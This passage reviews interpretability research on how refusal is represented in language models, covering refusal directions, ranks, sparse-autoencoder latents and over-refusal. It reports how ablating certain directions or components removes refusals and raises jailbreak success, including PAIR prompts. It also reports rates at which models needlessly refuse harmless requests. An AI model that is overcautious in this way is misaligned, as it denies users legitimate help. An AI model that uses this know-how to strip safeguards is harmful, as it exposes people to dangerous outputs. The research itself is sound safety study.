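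In the smaller models, ablating one direction produced most of the effect. Ablating more directions from the cone search together raised the attack success rate by only a few percentage points in three of the four models and by somewhat more in Qwen 3 8B. In Qwen 3 8B and 14B, ablating a single direction left most refusals in place, whichever extraction method supplied it. Directions from the faster method had a larger combined effect in the 8B model, but the 14B model still refused most harmful requests with five directions ablated. Ablating random directions changed nothing in either model, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the activations.

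The effect was much smaller when Winninger ablated every direction except the first. The directions differed even more in steering. In Qwen 3 8B, adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second did so for some requests but soon reduced the output to nonsense, and adding any of the other three had little or no effect. Only the first direction clearly meets the standard of monotonic scaling. Winninger could not say whether this reflects the model or an error in the implementation.

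This result is consistent with one main direction and several weaker ones that contribute to refusal but can't cause it. It doesn't refute the cones reported in 2025, because the cone search trains its directions to induce refusal and the faster method doesn't. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) used another extraction method in *SOM Directions are Better than One* and also found that ablating several directions, in their case closely related ones, suppressed refusal more effectively than ablating one.

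*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) supports the single-direction view for refusals that come from safety training. It reports that ablating one direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests, whether or not the prompt told the model to refuse unsafe requests. Several other ways of constructing a subspace, including clustering and SVD, also produced directions that worked. Refusals in more general contexts had a more complex geometry and seemed to occupy a different part of activation space, which is consistent with the separate directions that Joad and colleagues found for different kinds of refusal.

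This result is compatible with a cone, in which each direction is enough by itself. The larger Qwen 3 models are harder to reconcile with either view, because no single direction that Winninger tried was enough in them. They differ from the earlier models in size, training and the long reasoning before the answer, and any of these differences could be responsible. The methods could also have missed a direction that works, because they used activations from the prompt and not from the reasoning, which may determine whether the model refuses.

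## How many dimensions does safety training change inside the model?

Searching a finished model for refusal directions shows which interventions change its behaviour, but not which directions training created or strengthened. To identify those, researchers can record a model's activations on the same prompts before and after safety training, then count the independent directions that the differences span. Other researchers count the directions that activations on refused prompts span in a finished model. Published counts range from one to more than ten, and much of that variation comes from differences in counting method.

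### Effective rank and stable rank

Exact rank is of little use for measured data. Random variation leaves at least a trace of activity in every direction, so almost any matrix of activations has the highest rank its shape allows. Effective rank ignores the traces. It is the smallest number of singular directions that together make up a chosen share τ of the matrix's squared size:

effective rank = the smallest k for which (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) ÷ (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

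Stable rank needs no threshold:

stable rank = (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ÷ σ₁²

Take a matrix with singular values 10, 3, 2 and 1. Their squares are 100, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 114.

| Directions kept | Sum of squares | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 87.7% |
| 2 | 109 | 95.6% |
| 3 | 113 | 99.1% |
| 4 | 114 | 100% |

The effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 80%, 2 at 95% and 3 at 99%. The exact rank is 4, and the stable rank is 114 ÷ 100 = 1.14. All five numbers describe the same matrix, so a dimension count is hard to interpret without its threshold.

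The result also depends on whether researchers subtract the group's average first. Suppose four refused prompts have activations (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), measured from the average of the harmless prompts. The squared singular values are 400, 2 and 2, which gives a stable rank of 1.01. This mostly measures what the refused prompts have in common, which is the difference-in-means direction. Subtracting the refused prompts' own average, (10, 0, 0), leaves squared singular values of 2 and 2, so the stable rank becomes 2 and reflects only how the prompts differ from one another. Principal component analysis (PCA) is SVD after this subtraction, and the "variance explained" by a component is its share of the squared size that remains.

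Finally, the number of dimensions depends on what each row of the matrix represents. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) describes a PCA of seven refusal vectors, one for each kind of input to a model that accepts several media. The first component explained about 80% of the variance, and the paper concludes that the vectors lie in a two-dimensional subspace, consisting of a shared refusal direction and an offset for the type of input. But seven vectors span at most seven dimensions, and each vector summarises a whole class of inputs, which removes the differences between individual prompts. A PCA of individual prompts would probably need more components to reach 80%.

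### Fitting a map of the change

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured what safety training changed in Llama 3.1 8B. They started from the chat version, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, so their results describe the effect of further safety training. They trained the model on 1,300 harmful prompts, including requests disguised with published jailbreak methods, and 1,300 harmless ones, using supervised fine-tuning in one experiment and preference optimisation in another.

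At each layer, they compared the activation at the first token of the reply before training, x, with the activation at the same place afterwards, T(x). They then looked for the matrix W and the vector b that bring Wx + b closest to T(x), by average squared distance. A map of this form, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, is called affine. If training had changed nothing, the best fit would be b = 0 and W = I, the identity matrix, which returns every vector unaltered. The change in an activation is therefore

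T(x) − x ≈ (W − I)x + b

Applying SVD to W − I splits the change into separate parts:

T(x) − x ≈ σ₁u₁(v₁ᵀx) + σ₂u₂(v₂ᵀx) + … + b

Each v is a feature of the old activation, and the matching u is the direction in which training moved activations with that feature. If training had doubled the first entry of every activation and left the rest unchanged, W − I would have rank 1. Pan and colleagues studied the v vectors, which they called components. The dominant component is the one with the largest singular value.

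The method would not count a change that added the same vector to every activation, because b would absorb it and W − I would be zero. Yet steering induces refusal by adding a constant vector in this way. The count also leaves out features that the model already had. The researchers pointed out that a model that could recognise toxic content before the training would not need to change in that respect.

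The counts also depend partly on how W was fitted. Each row of W has 4,096 unknown numbers, one for each entry of an activation in this model, but the training set had only 2,600 prompts. Many matrices with different singular values therefore fit the data equally well, and the fitting procedure determines which one is used.

### What changed in Llama 3.1 8B

The training lowered the average score across all the jailbreak methods from 0.65 to 0.05 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that uses a language model to score how harmful replies are. The model correctly refused or answered about 90% of the test prompts.

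At every layer, a few components accounted for most of the change. After supervised training, the effective rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers, whichever threshold the researchers used. It then rose to a peak around layer 20 of 32 and fell back to 1 in the last layer. After preference optimisation, the effective rank kept rising until the last layer.

Pan and colleagues suggested that preference data lead to more varied outputs and so to more directions. Their main text describes the supervised targets as refusals, but their appendix describes them as labels, "safe" or "unsafe". A model that only has to choose between two labels needs little more than one direction in its last layer, so the final rank of 1 may reflect the labels rather than refusal.

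They read the rank of 1 in the early layers as a sign that training had neither introduced nor strengthened any directions there. The rank can't establish this, because it doesn't measure the size of a change. A change along a single direction has an effective rank of 1 whether it is large or tiny.

The researchers tested how well the dominant component predicted whether the model would refuse, and compared it with a refusal direction of the kind Arditi and colleagues had extracted. Both were accurate in later layers, but the refusal direction did better in early layers. The researchers then picked the best predictor from the first 100 components at each layer. In early layers, this component came closer to the refusal direction's accuracy, although the two were almost perpendicular. Picking the best of many candidates inflates accuracy, but components taken directly from the activations,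 instead of from the change from safety training, failed to predict refusal even when the best ones were picked in the same way.

Pan and colleagues concluded that the refusal direction combines several safety features. Perpendicular directions can predict the same outcome if the features they represent tend to occur together, but prediction alone doesn't show that the model uses any of these directions.

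### What the smaller components respond to

The researchers also made a theoretical argument that if training has converged, every component must contribute to the training objective, since one that contributed nothing could be removed without loss. But a model with a useless component scores exactly as well as the same model without it, so training can converge with such components still in place. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given component does anything.

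A component from SVD has to be interpreted after it is found, because nobody chose two sets of prompts to define it, as they would for a difference in means. Pan and colleagues did this by adapting layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a number computed by a network among the inputs that produced it. The method works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, and keeps the total constant. In their version, the number is the squared amount of a component in an activation, (vᵀx)². If an activation contains 3 of a component, the method distributes 9, perhaps giving 6 to one token of the prompt, 4 to another and −1 to a third that worked against the component. They could also distribute the total among components at an earlier layer, which showed how one component fed into another.

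They illustrated the method with a hand-written jailbreak prompt. At layers 14 and 15, most of the relevance for the dominant component went to words for the harmful subject. The smaller components at layer 14 responded to the way the request was presented:

| Component at layer 14 | Words with the most relevance | Contribution to the dominant component at layer 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dominant) | The harmful subject | 0.517 |
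| 2 | Imaginary or hypothetical framing | −0.108 |
| 5 | The name ChatGPT, common in role-play prompts | 0.094 |
| 6 | Imaginary framing with a scripted, agreeable opening | 0.086 |

The contributions are averages over the training prompts. The dominant component at layer 25 is associated with refusal, so hypothetical framing appears to make refusal slightly less likely, while the role-play signal makes it slightly more likely. The interpretations are less certain than the averages, because the published words come from a single prompt and the researchers named the components by reading them.

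The sixth component's pattern matched prompts produced by PAIR, a jailbreak method that tends to place a harmful request in an imagined scenario. Removing this component while the trained model was generating text eliminated its ability to refuse PAIR prompts, but it still refused the other kinds of jailbreak. Removing the dominant component at layer 25 eliminated refusal altogether.

They checked for general damage by measuring perplexity on the answers in a set of ordinary instructions. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. It was 6.59 after supervised training, 7.04 with the dominant component removed and 7.32 with the sixth removed. The original chat model scored 7.10, so neither removal did serious harm. Removing the sixth component hurt prediction of ordinary text more than removing the dominant one, even though the sixth has a smaller singular value.

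This is good evidence that safety training added at least one narrow defence alongside a general one. The role-play and hypothetical components weren't tested separately this way, and all the rank measurements come from one model. Pan and colleagues expected the effective rank to grow with larger models and more varied training data.

### Do needless refusals have more dimensions?

Over-refusal might differ in structure from the refusal of harmful requests, since a model can misread a harmless request in many ways. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared the two, again in Llama 3.1 8B, using 270 prompts built around five tasks, such as translating a sentence or judging whether its tone is positive. Some of the sentences sounded alarming, and refusing to translate one of these counted as an over-refusal. The model produced 48 over-refusals and 25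 refusals of harmful requests.

In a PCA of layer 11 activations, 8 components were enough to explain 80% of the variance for refusals of harmful requests, while over-refusals required 11. The first component explained 31% of the variance for refusals of harmful requests and 23% for over-refusals. The researchers concluded that over-refusal is spread over more directions, so a single vector cannot correct it.

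The counts are weak support for this because larger samples tend to need more components even if they come from the same source. After the average is subtracted, 25 activations can vary in at most 24 dimensions and 48 in at most 47. As a share of that maximum, the over-refusals needed fewer components (11 of 47) than the harmful requests (8 of 24). On the other hand, the harmful requests came from all five tasks and the over-refusals from only two, which should have made the harmful group more varied. Comparing samples of equal size would be more informative. PCA also counts all variation among refused prompts, including differences in topic and wording that may have nothing to do with refusal.

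The researchers computed one difference-in-means direction for refusal of harmful requests and another for over-refusal, and found a cosine similarity of 0.47 between them. Ablating the direction for harmful requests lowered the refusal rate on those requests from 65% to 20%, but lowered the over-refusal rate only from 55% to 25%. Using this direction to correct over-refusal would therefore remove a larger share of the wanted refusals than of the unwanted ones. A method that adapted its correction to the task eliminated over-refusals in the test, but it also reduced refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 30%.

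Maskey and colleagues later expanded the study to 3,725 prompts, twelve tasks and three models. They computed a refusal direction for each task and measured how much of each set of directions the single best direction could capture.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

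Only the Llama model shows a wide gap, so the researchers described their claim about over-refusal as established there and weaker in the other two models. In Llama, a single vector misses many of the over-refusals. A single vector may also be a poor correction in the other two models, but for a different reason. In Gemma 3, the cosine between the over-refusal direction and the direction for harmful requests was 0.90, compared with 0.67 in Llama on the larger dataset. When the directions are as close as they are in Gemma 3, a vector that removes over-refusals will also remove many of the wanted refusals.

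### Why refusal is so concentrated

These measurements don't explain why refusals of requests as different as fraud and weapons share a direction. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) proposes that many refusals in the training data begin with similar wording, so training pushes the activations for very different prompts in the same direction.

The argument starts from the last layer. A language model stores one vector wₖ for each token k it can produce, and scores the token by the dot product of wₖ with the final activation. If the training example's refusal begins with token r, the gradient of the loss on that token with respect to the final activation is

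g = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …) − wᵣ

where pₖ is the probability that the model currently gives to token k. Training moves activations against the gradient, so it moves them towards wᵣ and away from the tokens the model would otherwise have produced. If every refusal begins with "I", the term wᵣ is the same for every prompt. Unless the other term cancels it or varies a great deal, the gradients all point in similar directions.

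Labunets expresses the variety of openings as a stable rank. Write the openings as a matrix with one row per training example and one column per token, placing a 1 in the column of the token that begins the refusal and 0 everywhere else. The columns are perpendicular, and their squared singular values are simply the number of times each opening occurs. So

stable rank of the openings = number of examples ÷ number with the most common opening

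If all 80 refusals in a dataset begin with "I", the stable rank is 1. If 40 begin with "I", 20 with "Sorry" and 20 with "Unfortunately", it is 80 ÷ 40 = 2. For a given number of different openings, the stable rank is highest when they are equally common.

This variety may not survive when carried back through the network to the middle layers, where refusal directions are most effective. Labunets proves that multiplying by a matrix can change a stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest. With κ = 3, this bound allows a ninefold rise or fall at each layer. The proof also assumes that every prompt passes through the same matrix, which is untrue of a transformer. The actual change in stable rank therefore has to be measured.

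### The experiments on OLMo-2

Labunets ran the measurements on OLMo-2 1B, a model with 16 layers and 2,048-dimensional activations. The Allen Institute for AI has published versions of it from successive stages of training. The base version hardly refused anything, and its difference-in-means direction had no useful effect. The version after supervised fine-tuning had a working refusal direction. That direction stayed much the same through the later stages, but ablating it had a larger effect.

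To link the refusal direction to training, Labunets took 60 prompts from each of seven datasets of mostly harmful requests. For each prompt, he made one very small training step towards the first token of a refusal, recorded how the activation changed and undid the step. The average change pointed along the refusal direction. Steps towards the opening of a compliant answer, or towards random English words, moved the activations the opposite way. The stable ranks of these changes and of the refused prompts' activations were similar, around 1 to 3 out of a possible 60.

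These low numbers are compatible with the 8 and 11 components that Maskey and colleagues counted. Labunets measured activations from the harmless average without subtracting the refused group's own average, so the shared refusal direction dominates his count. The evidence for the remaining directions is less clear. In the middle layer he examined, the overlap between the subspaces depended more on the dataset than on whether the target was a refusal.

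He then paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from a pool of 1 to 16 openings, keeping the model's weights frozen. The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings and roughly doubled between layer 15 and layer 7, so the variety reached the middle of the network.

In a second test on a frozen model, he selected sets of 80 prompts whose recorded refusals began in more or fewer different ways. The sets with more varied openings had activations of higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction had less effect on them. The openings cannot have caused this, since the model wasn't being trained and its own refusals began in much less varied ways than the recorded ones. Prompts with more varied refusals may also be more varied themselves, which could explain the result.

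The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts the same. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with a set of refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings in nearly equal numbers, and trained a separate copy of the model on each version. He compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. More openings led to a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers, and to a smaller drop in refusals when he ablated the difference-in-means direction. The largest drop at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16.

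This is causal evidence that varied openings can make refusal less dependent on one direction, at least in a model with 1 billion weights. The broader explanation remains unproven. The model had already been through safety training, the new refusals concerned harmless questions, and Labunets computed each direction from the same prompts on which he tested it. He did not ablate several directions at once, so refusal may have become harder to remove or may only have spread over a few more directions. His derivation covers only supervised training on the first token of the reply, while most chat models also go through preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. He considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

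Other findings are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it. Arditi and colleagues noticed that models from the same family begin their refusals with the same few words, and in Llama 3.1 the two-label targets coincided with a rank of 1 in the last layer. Arditi and colleagues also found that the base versions of the models they compared already expressed the refusal direction on harmful prompts, which fits the explanation less easily. Repetitive refusals cannot have created that signal, but they might explain why training linked refusal to it. Training larger base models on the same harmful requests with different refusal openings would be a decisive test.

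### Variance and causal importance

A direction can account for most of the variance in a model's activations and have no effect on refusal. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents the prompt's topic and is 100 for half of prompts and −100 for the rest, while the second entry is 0 for half and 2 for the rest. The variances are 10,000 and 1, so the first entry explains 99.99% of the total. If the model refuses whenever the second entry exceeds 1, setting the first entry to zero changes no decisions, while setting the second to zero stops every refusal.

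Real models show milder versions of this mismatch. The sixth component in Llama 3.1 was a minor part of the change, but it was necessary for refusing one class of jailbreaks. Conversely, steering Qwen 3 8B along the lower-ranked directions that Winninger extracted did little to make it refuse. Labunets similarly notes that stable rank can be high at a layer where the refusal direction has little effect and low at one where it has a strong effect.

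Pan and colleagues intervened on individual components from their own count, but reported separate results for only two. Maskey and colleagues and Labunets instead ablated a difference-in-means direction. The 8 and 11 components in the over-refusal study and the 80% figure for different kinds of input therefore describe variance, and it remains unknown how many of those dimensions affect whether a model refuses.

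## What separate features make up a refusal?

The directions found by SVD and PCA need not match features the model uses. To look for such features, some researchers compute a separate refusal direction for each kind of request. Others train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Results from both methods suggest that different refusals share a common part but also have distinct parts. The size of the common part is less certain than the published figures imply, because some of the overlap comes from how the researchers set up their comparisons.

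### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes one number for each latent, which is one of its learned units:

zⱼ = wⱼᵀx + aⱼ if that sum exceeds a threshold θⱼ, and 0 otherwise

The decoder has a direction dⱼ for every latent and adds these directions up in the amounts that the encoder found:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + b

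Training adjusts the vectors, thresholds and constants so that x̂ is close to x while most z values are zero. Researchers call this design JumpReLU. A common alternative, Top-k, keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) used a Top-k SAE with 24,576 latents for activations of 3,072 numbers, and allowed 32 to be active at a time.

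Suppose activations have only two entries and three kinds of request produce (4, 3), (4, −3) and (5, 0). An SAE has three latents with the directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.8, −0.6) and (1, 0). It encodes with the same vectors, all its constants are zero, and every threshold is 4.5. For the activation (4, 3), the encoder computes 5, 1.4 and 4. Only the first latent exceeds its threshold and is active, so the decoder returns 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3). Each of the other two requests activates a different latent in the same way.

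SVD cannot give each request its own direction here, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. It describes (4, 3) as a mixture of both. An SAE can have many more latents than an activation has entries, because its directions can lie at any angle to one another. SVD calculates its directions from the data alone, but an SAE's latents also depend on how many latents the researchers allow, how few can be active at once and chance variation in training, so the same data can produce different latents.

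### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed directions for eleven kinds of request. Six concerned safety or content policy. Four came from a benchmark of requests that a model should decline because they lack information, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. The last kind is labelled "over-refusal", but they computed its direction by comparing unsafe requests from the benchmark XSTest with harmless requests that resemble them.

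Each direction was the difference in means between 32 requests that should be declined and 32 harmless ones. When the researchers drew new samples of the same kind, the resulting directions had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99 with one another, so the differences between kinds are too large to be sampling noise. Subject matter doesn't explain these differences either, since each kind included prompts from many of the 18 subject areas.

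The cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 that the researchers call typical in Gemma 2 9B are the middle of a wide spread. Of the 55 pairs in their full table, 18 fall in this range, 26 lie above it and 11 below. Averaging the figures by group brings out a pattern:

| Pairs of directions | Number of pairs | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Both from safety and content policy (including XSTest) | 21 | 0.71 |
| Both from the four other kinds | 6 | 0.64 |
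| One from each group | 28 | 0.42 |

The method can produce a cosine near 0.5 between two directions that share no refusal component, because ten of the eleven directions subtract the average of prompts from the same harmless pool. Suppose that the averages of two groups of refused prompts and the harmless group are all equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions, which both start at the harmless corner, meet at 60 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.5. An average cosine of 0.42 between the groups is therefore weak evidence that they have anything in common, while 0.71 does indicate that the safety kinds resemble one another.

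*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving each kind of refusal its own harmless comparison. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format. One prompt in each set asked for something unknowable, such as the phone number of an invented person, and one asked for something sensitive, such as the phone number of a real person. The other two were minimally edited versions of these that a model should answer. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and a further-trained version of each.

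The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar, so 85% to 90% of each direction's squared length lies along the line halfway between them. This is better evidence for a large common part, but the team tested only clear cases, keeping prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended.

The overlap between the two kinds of refusal was not symmetrical. A classifier trained to separate refused from answered prompts on the safety pairs was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge pairs. One trained on the knowledge pairs was 58% to 63% accurate on the safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Signals specific to each kind of refusal became prominent mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues describe refusal as a process in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

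### Adding and removing each direction

In all three models that Joad and colleagues tested (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B), the eleven directions had similar effects when added. At the strength used in their main comparison, the refusal and over-refusal rates both reached at least 90% in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and direction. The clearest exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left both rates close to their starting point of 50%.

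When a model refuses almost everything, the effects of the directions can't differ much. At three tenths of the full strength in Gemma, every direction led the model to refuse 91% to 99% of harmful requests, but over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%. Even when the directions were compared at the same refusal rate of 98%, over-refusal ranged from 65% to 88%. The researchers acknowledge that the near-identical results occur at high strength, where curves that differ at moderate strength converge.

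The similarity may arise because every direction contains some of the same safety direction. In Gemma, the direction for incomplete requests has a cosine of 0.13 with the general safety direction, so adding 100 units of it also adds about 13 units of the safety direction. Adding the safety direction alone gave an over-refusal rate of 25% at 10 units and 59% at 30. The incomplete-request direction gave 88% at 100 units, more than its safety component would account for. This comparison is rough. The over-refusal rates at the weakest strength are also below the unaltered model's rate, which the test set fixes at 50%. This is odd, because adding these directions should increase refusal.

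Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. The next table shows the share of requests each model still refused after the researchers removed a single direction derived from safety prompts.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Lacks information | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Has no determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
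| Exceeds the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Safety concerns, same benchmark | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |

The often-quoted finding that 30% to 50% of refusals remain on non-safety requests fits Gemma, but only partly fits Llama and Qwen. Llama also kept refusing 43% of one set of safety requests, so the remaining refusals aren't limited to non-safety requests. The comparison is cleanest for Gemma because the researchers chose the test prompts based on what Gemma refused. Some of the remaining refusals in Llama and Qwen may be on prompts that these models already treated differently.

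The effect of ablation also depended heavily on which prompts the direction came from. In Gemma, removing any one of the eleven directions turned at most 14% of refusals into answers on a common test set, although adding the same directions made the model refuse nearly everything. A direction averaged over all eleven kinds had a larger effect, which Joad and colleagues take as evidence of a common core. They report this effect as 70% to 87% in the main text, but their appendix lists these figures under other selections of prompts. The direction that mixed the kinds evenly averaged 35% to 46% over five random draws. This supports a common component, but a less dominant one than the main-text figures suggest.

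### Whether a model refuses, and how

The researchers concluded that the directions differ mainly in how a model refuses. To test this, they had a language model sort the steered replies to 25 harmful requests per direction by the reason they gave. In Gemma, the reasons differed clearly by direction. The directions for tasks beyond the model's abilities and for treating it as a person produced only replies about the limits of an AI. The direction for incomplete requests mostly produced replies that expressed confusion about what the user meant, and the safety directions mainly produced replies about harm or ethics.

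The other models followed this pattern less closely. In Llama, the most common reason under the "person" direction was safety, at 48% of replies. In Qwen, 60% of the replies under the incomplete-request direction were not refusals.

A second experiment in Gemma kept the topics fixed and changed the kind of refusal that the prompts invited. A language model rewrote the 32 prompts used to build a direction, and the researchers rebuilt the direction from the new versions. One of the six changes tested had a large effect. When safety prompts became requests beyond the model's abilities, replies that cited such limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Asked about human taxidermy, the steered model no longer called it illegal and instead explained that an AI can't act in the physical world. Three changes moved the count by only four to seven replies out of 50, which could be chance, and two did not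 increase the intended kind of refusal.

The conclusion that the choice of direction affects only how a model refuses holds well when directions are added in Gemma. When directions are ablated, the choice clearly also affects whether a model refuses. These findings are compatible because adding any of many different directions can trigger a refusal that normally depends on only some of them.

This evidence doesn't refute the claim that refusal involves several independent mechanisms, but it adds little support. Wollschläger and colleagues based the claim on directions for harmful requests that met their criterion of representational independence, which the study of eleven kinds of refusal did not measure. Ablation does indicate that refusing a harmful request and declining an impossible one depend on partly different components. There is less reason to divide refusals of harmful requests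 further, because the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 in Gemma, and one ablation removed nearly all refusals of both.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* similarly distinguishes refusals that come from safety training, which one direction controls, from general refusals. It measures steering dimensionality, the smallest number of directions beyond which using more does not improve control, either by addition or by ablation. For general refusals, such as declining to explain nuclear fusion because the prompt says to refuse everything, even five directions were not enough for reliable control in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. General refusal may have more than five dimensions, or the extraction methods may have missed the right ones. In the Qwen model, ablating three or more directions began to make replies incoherent,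 which limits what we can conclude from the tests with more directions.

### Shared and specific latents

To look for features behind the eleven directions, Joad and colleagues used existing SAEs for Gemma and Llama. They read the latents at one token, just before the reply begins, and gave each latent a refusal separation score:

score = (share of refused harmful prompts on which it is active) − (share of answered harmless prompts on which it is active)

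A latent that is active on 45 of 50 refused prompts and 5 of 50 answered ones scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A latent that is active on every prompt scores 0, even if its activation is ten times as strong on the refused ones, because the score depends only on whether the activation is above the latent's threshold.

For each kind of refusal, the researchers averaged the decoder directions of the ten highest-scoring latents and added the result to the model's activations during generation. In Gemma, this raised both refusals and over-refusals, much as the difference-in-means directions had, while randomly chosen latents had much weaker effects. The results were less consistent in Llama, where the latents for refusing to help with crimes, at the highest strength, made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones.

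The Gemma SAEs had 16,384 latents at each of three layers. When the researchers listed the top 1,000 for each of eleven kinds of refusal, between 878 and 893 appeared in every list. Refusals over safety concerns, incomplete requests and unsupported tasks had the most latents of their own. The researchers infer that refusals share a reusable core of latents and also use others specific to particular styles and subjects.

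The core is probably real, but this count overstates it. Most kinds share a pool of harmless prompts, so the second half of the score is similar across the lists. A list of 1,000 is also long for a method that activates few latents per prompt. Many entries may have scores close to zero, in which case the overlap partly reflects how the ranking breaks ties. Comparing lists of the ten latents that the team used for steering would be a stricter test. The researchers name seven latents that recurred among the top ten in different settings.

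Describing what the shared latents represent is harder. GPT-4 proposed a label for each one after reading the 20 prompts that activated it most. It labelled latent 7137 "Missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data and "Malware and doxxing requests" on the prompts about crime. The researchers conclude that such latents respond to different things in different contexts. But GPT-4 was given only prompts about crime in the second case, so the label may have changed because of the sample. Some of the specific latents also look more like topics than styles of refusal, such as one labelled "Scenic and portrait drawing".

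### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Reading activations at a single token can miss a feature that the model represents earlier in the prompt. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the last token of the user's request with the last template token before the reply. It studied three older models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B.

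At both positions, they computed one average activation for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless ones. They then examined harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. At the end of the request, the activations of these exceptions usually lay closer to the average that matched the request's harmfulness. At the last template token, they lay closer to the average that matched the model's decision, although in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers.

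The difference in means at each of the two token positions gave a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. The low cosine similarity is weak evidence on its own that the features are separate, since the model computes different things at the two positions.

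Zhao and colleagues found stronger evidence by asking after each request whether it could cause harm, so that the model should answer "Certainly" if the request was harmful and "No" if it wasn't. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. Adding the harmfulness direction can't simply make the model more likely to agree, because it led to refusals when the extra question was absent. The model's judgement of harm and its tendency to refuse are therefore at least partly separable.

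The team used this separation to build a detector that detects harmfulness from the model's own activations, and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier. On harmless requests that the three models had wrongly refused, the detector was right 79% to 100% of the time and Llama Guard 50% to 84%. On harmful requests that the models had answered, the detector did better than Llama Guard for the two Llama models and slightly worse for Qwen.

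Zhao and colleagues also report that refusal directions are similar across categories of risk, while harmfulness directions vary. This seems to contradict the finding of eleven distinct directions, which come from a token after the request. The two results disagree less when only safety categories are compared, since the cosines between those directions in Gemma were mostly high.

A result on needless refusals is harder to reconcile with the idea that activations just before the reply mainly reflect the decision to refuse. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues compared harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered, so that only the decision differed. On that view, the resulting direction should be close to the usual one, which compares refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, but their cosine was about 0.10. When they compared refused and answered harmful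 prompts, the cosine with the usual direction was between 0.47 and 0.68. The usual direction seems to mix harmfulness and refusal, in proportions that may depend on the model. Maskey and colleagues found much closer agreement between needless and warranted refusals in other models.

### Amplifying a refusal latent

If a latent represents refusal, developers might strengthen a model's safeguards by raising that latent alone. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in 2024 with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They collected the latents that were active while the model refused one typical harmful request, which gave them fewer than 100 candidates. Then they held each one at a high value and counted refusals on 250 other prompts. Several candidates raised the refusal rate but many did not, so a latent's activity during a refusal is a poor guide to its effect.

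They took the most effective latent and fixed it at one of two values, 10 or 12, whatever the input:

| Measure | Unaltered | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Success of attacks spread over several turns | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
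| TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The refusal figures come from WildGuard prompts. The researchers saw no refusals of benchmark questions, so over-refusal does not explain the losses on the last three tests. They suggest that the features behind refusal are entangled with general abilities. The size of the intervention may also contribute, since fixing a latent at a high value also changes the activations on arithmetic questions. A system prompt that advised the model to consider safety reduced the success of multi-turn attacks slightly further, to 29.4%, and left MMLU at 68.0%, but it was less effective against single unsafe requests.

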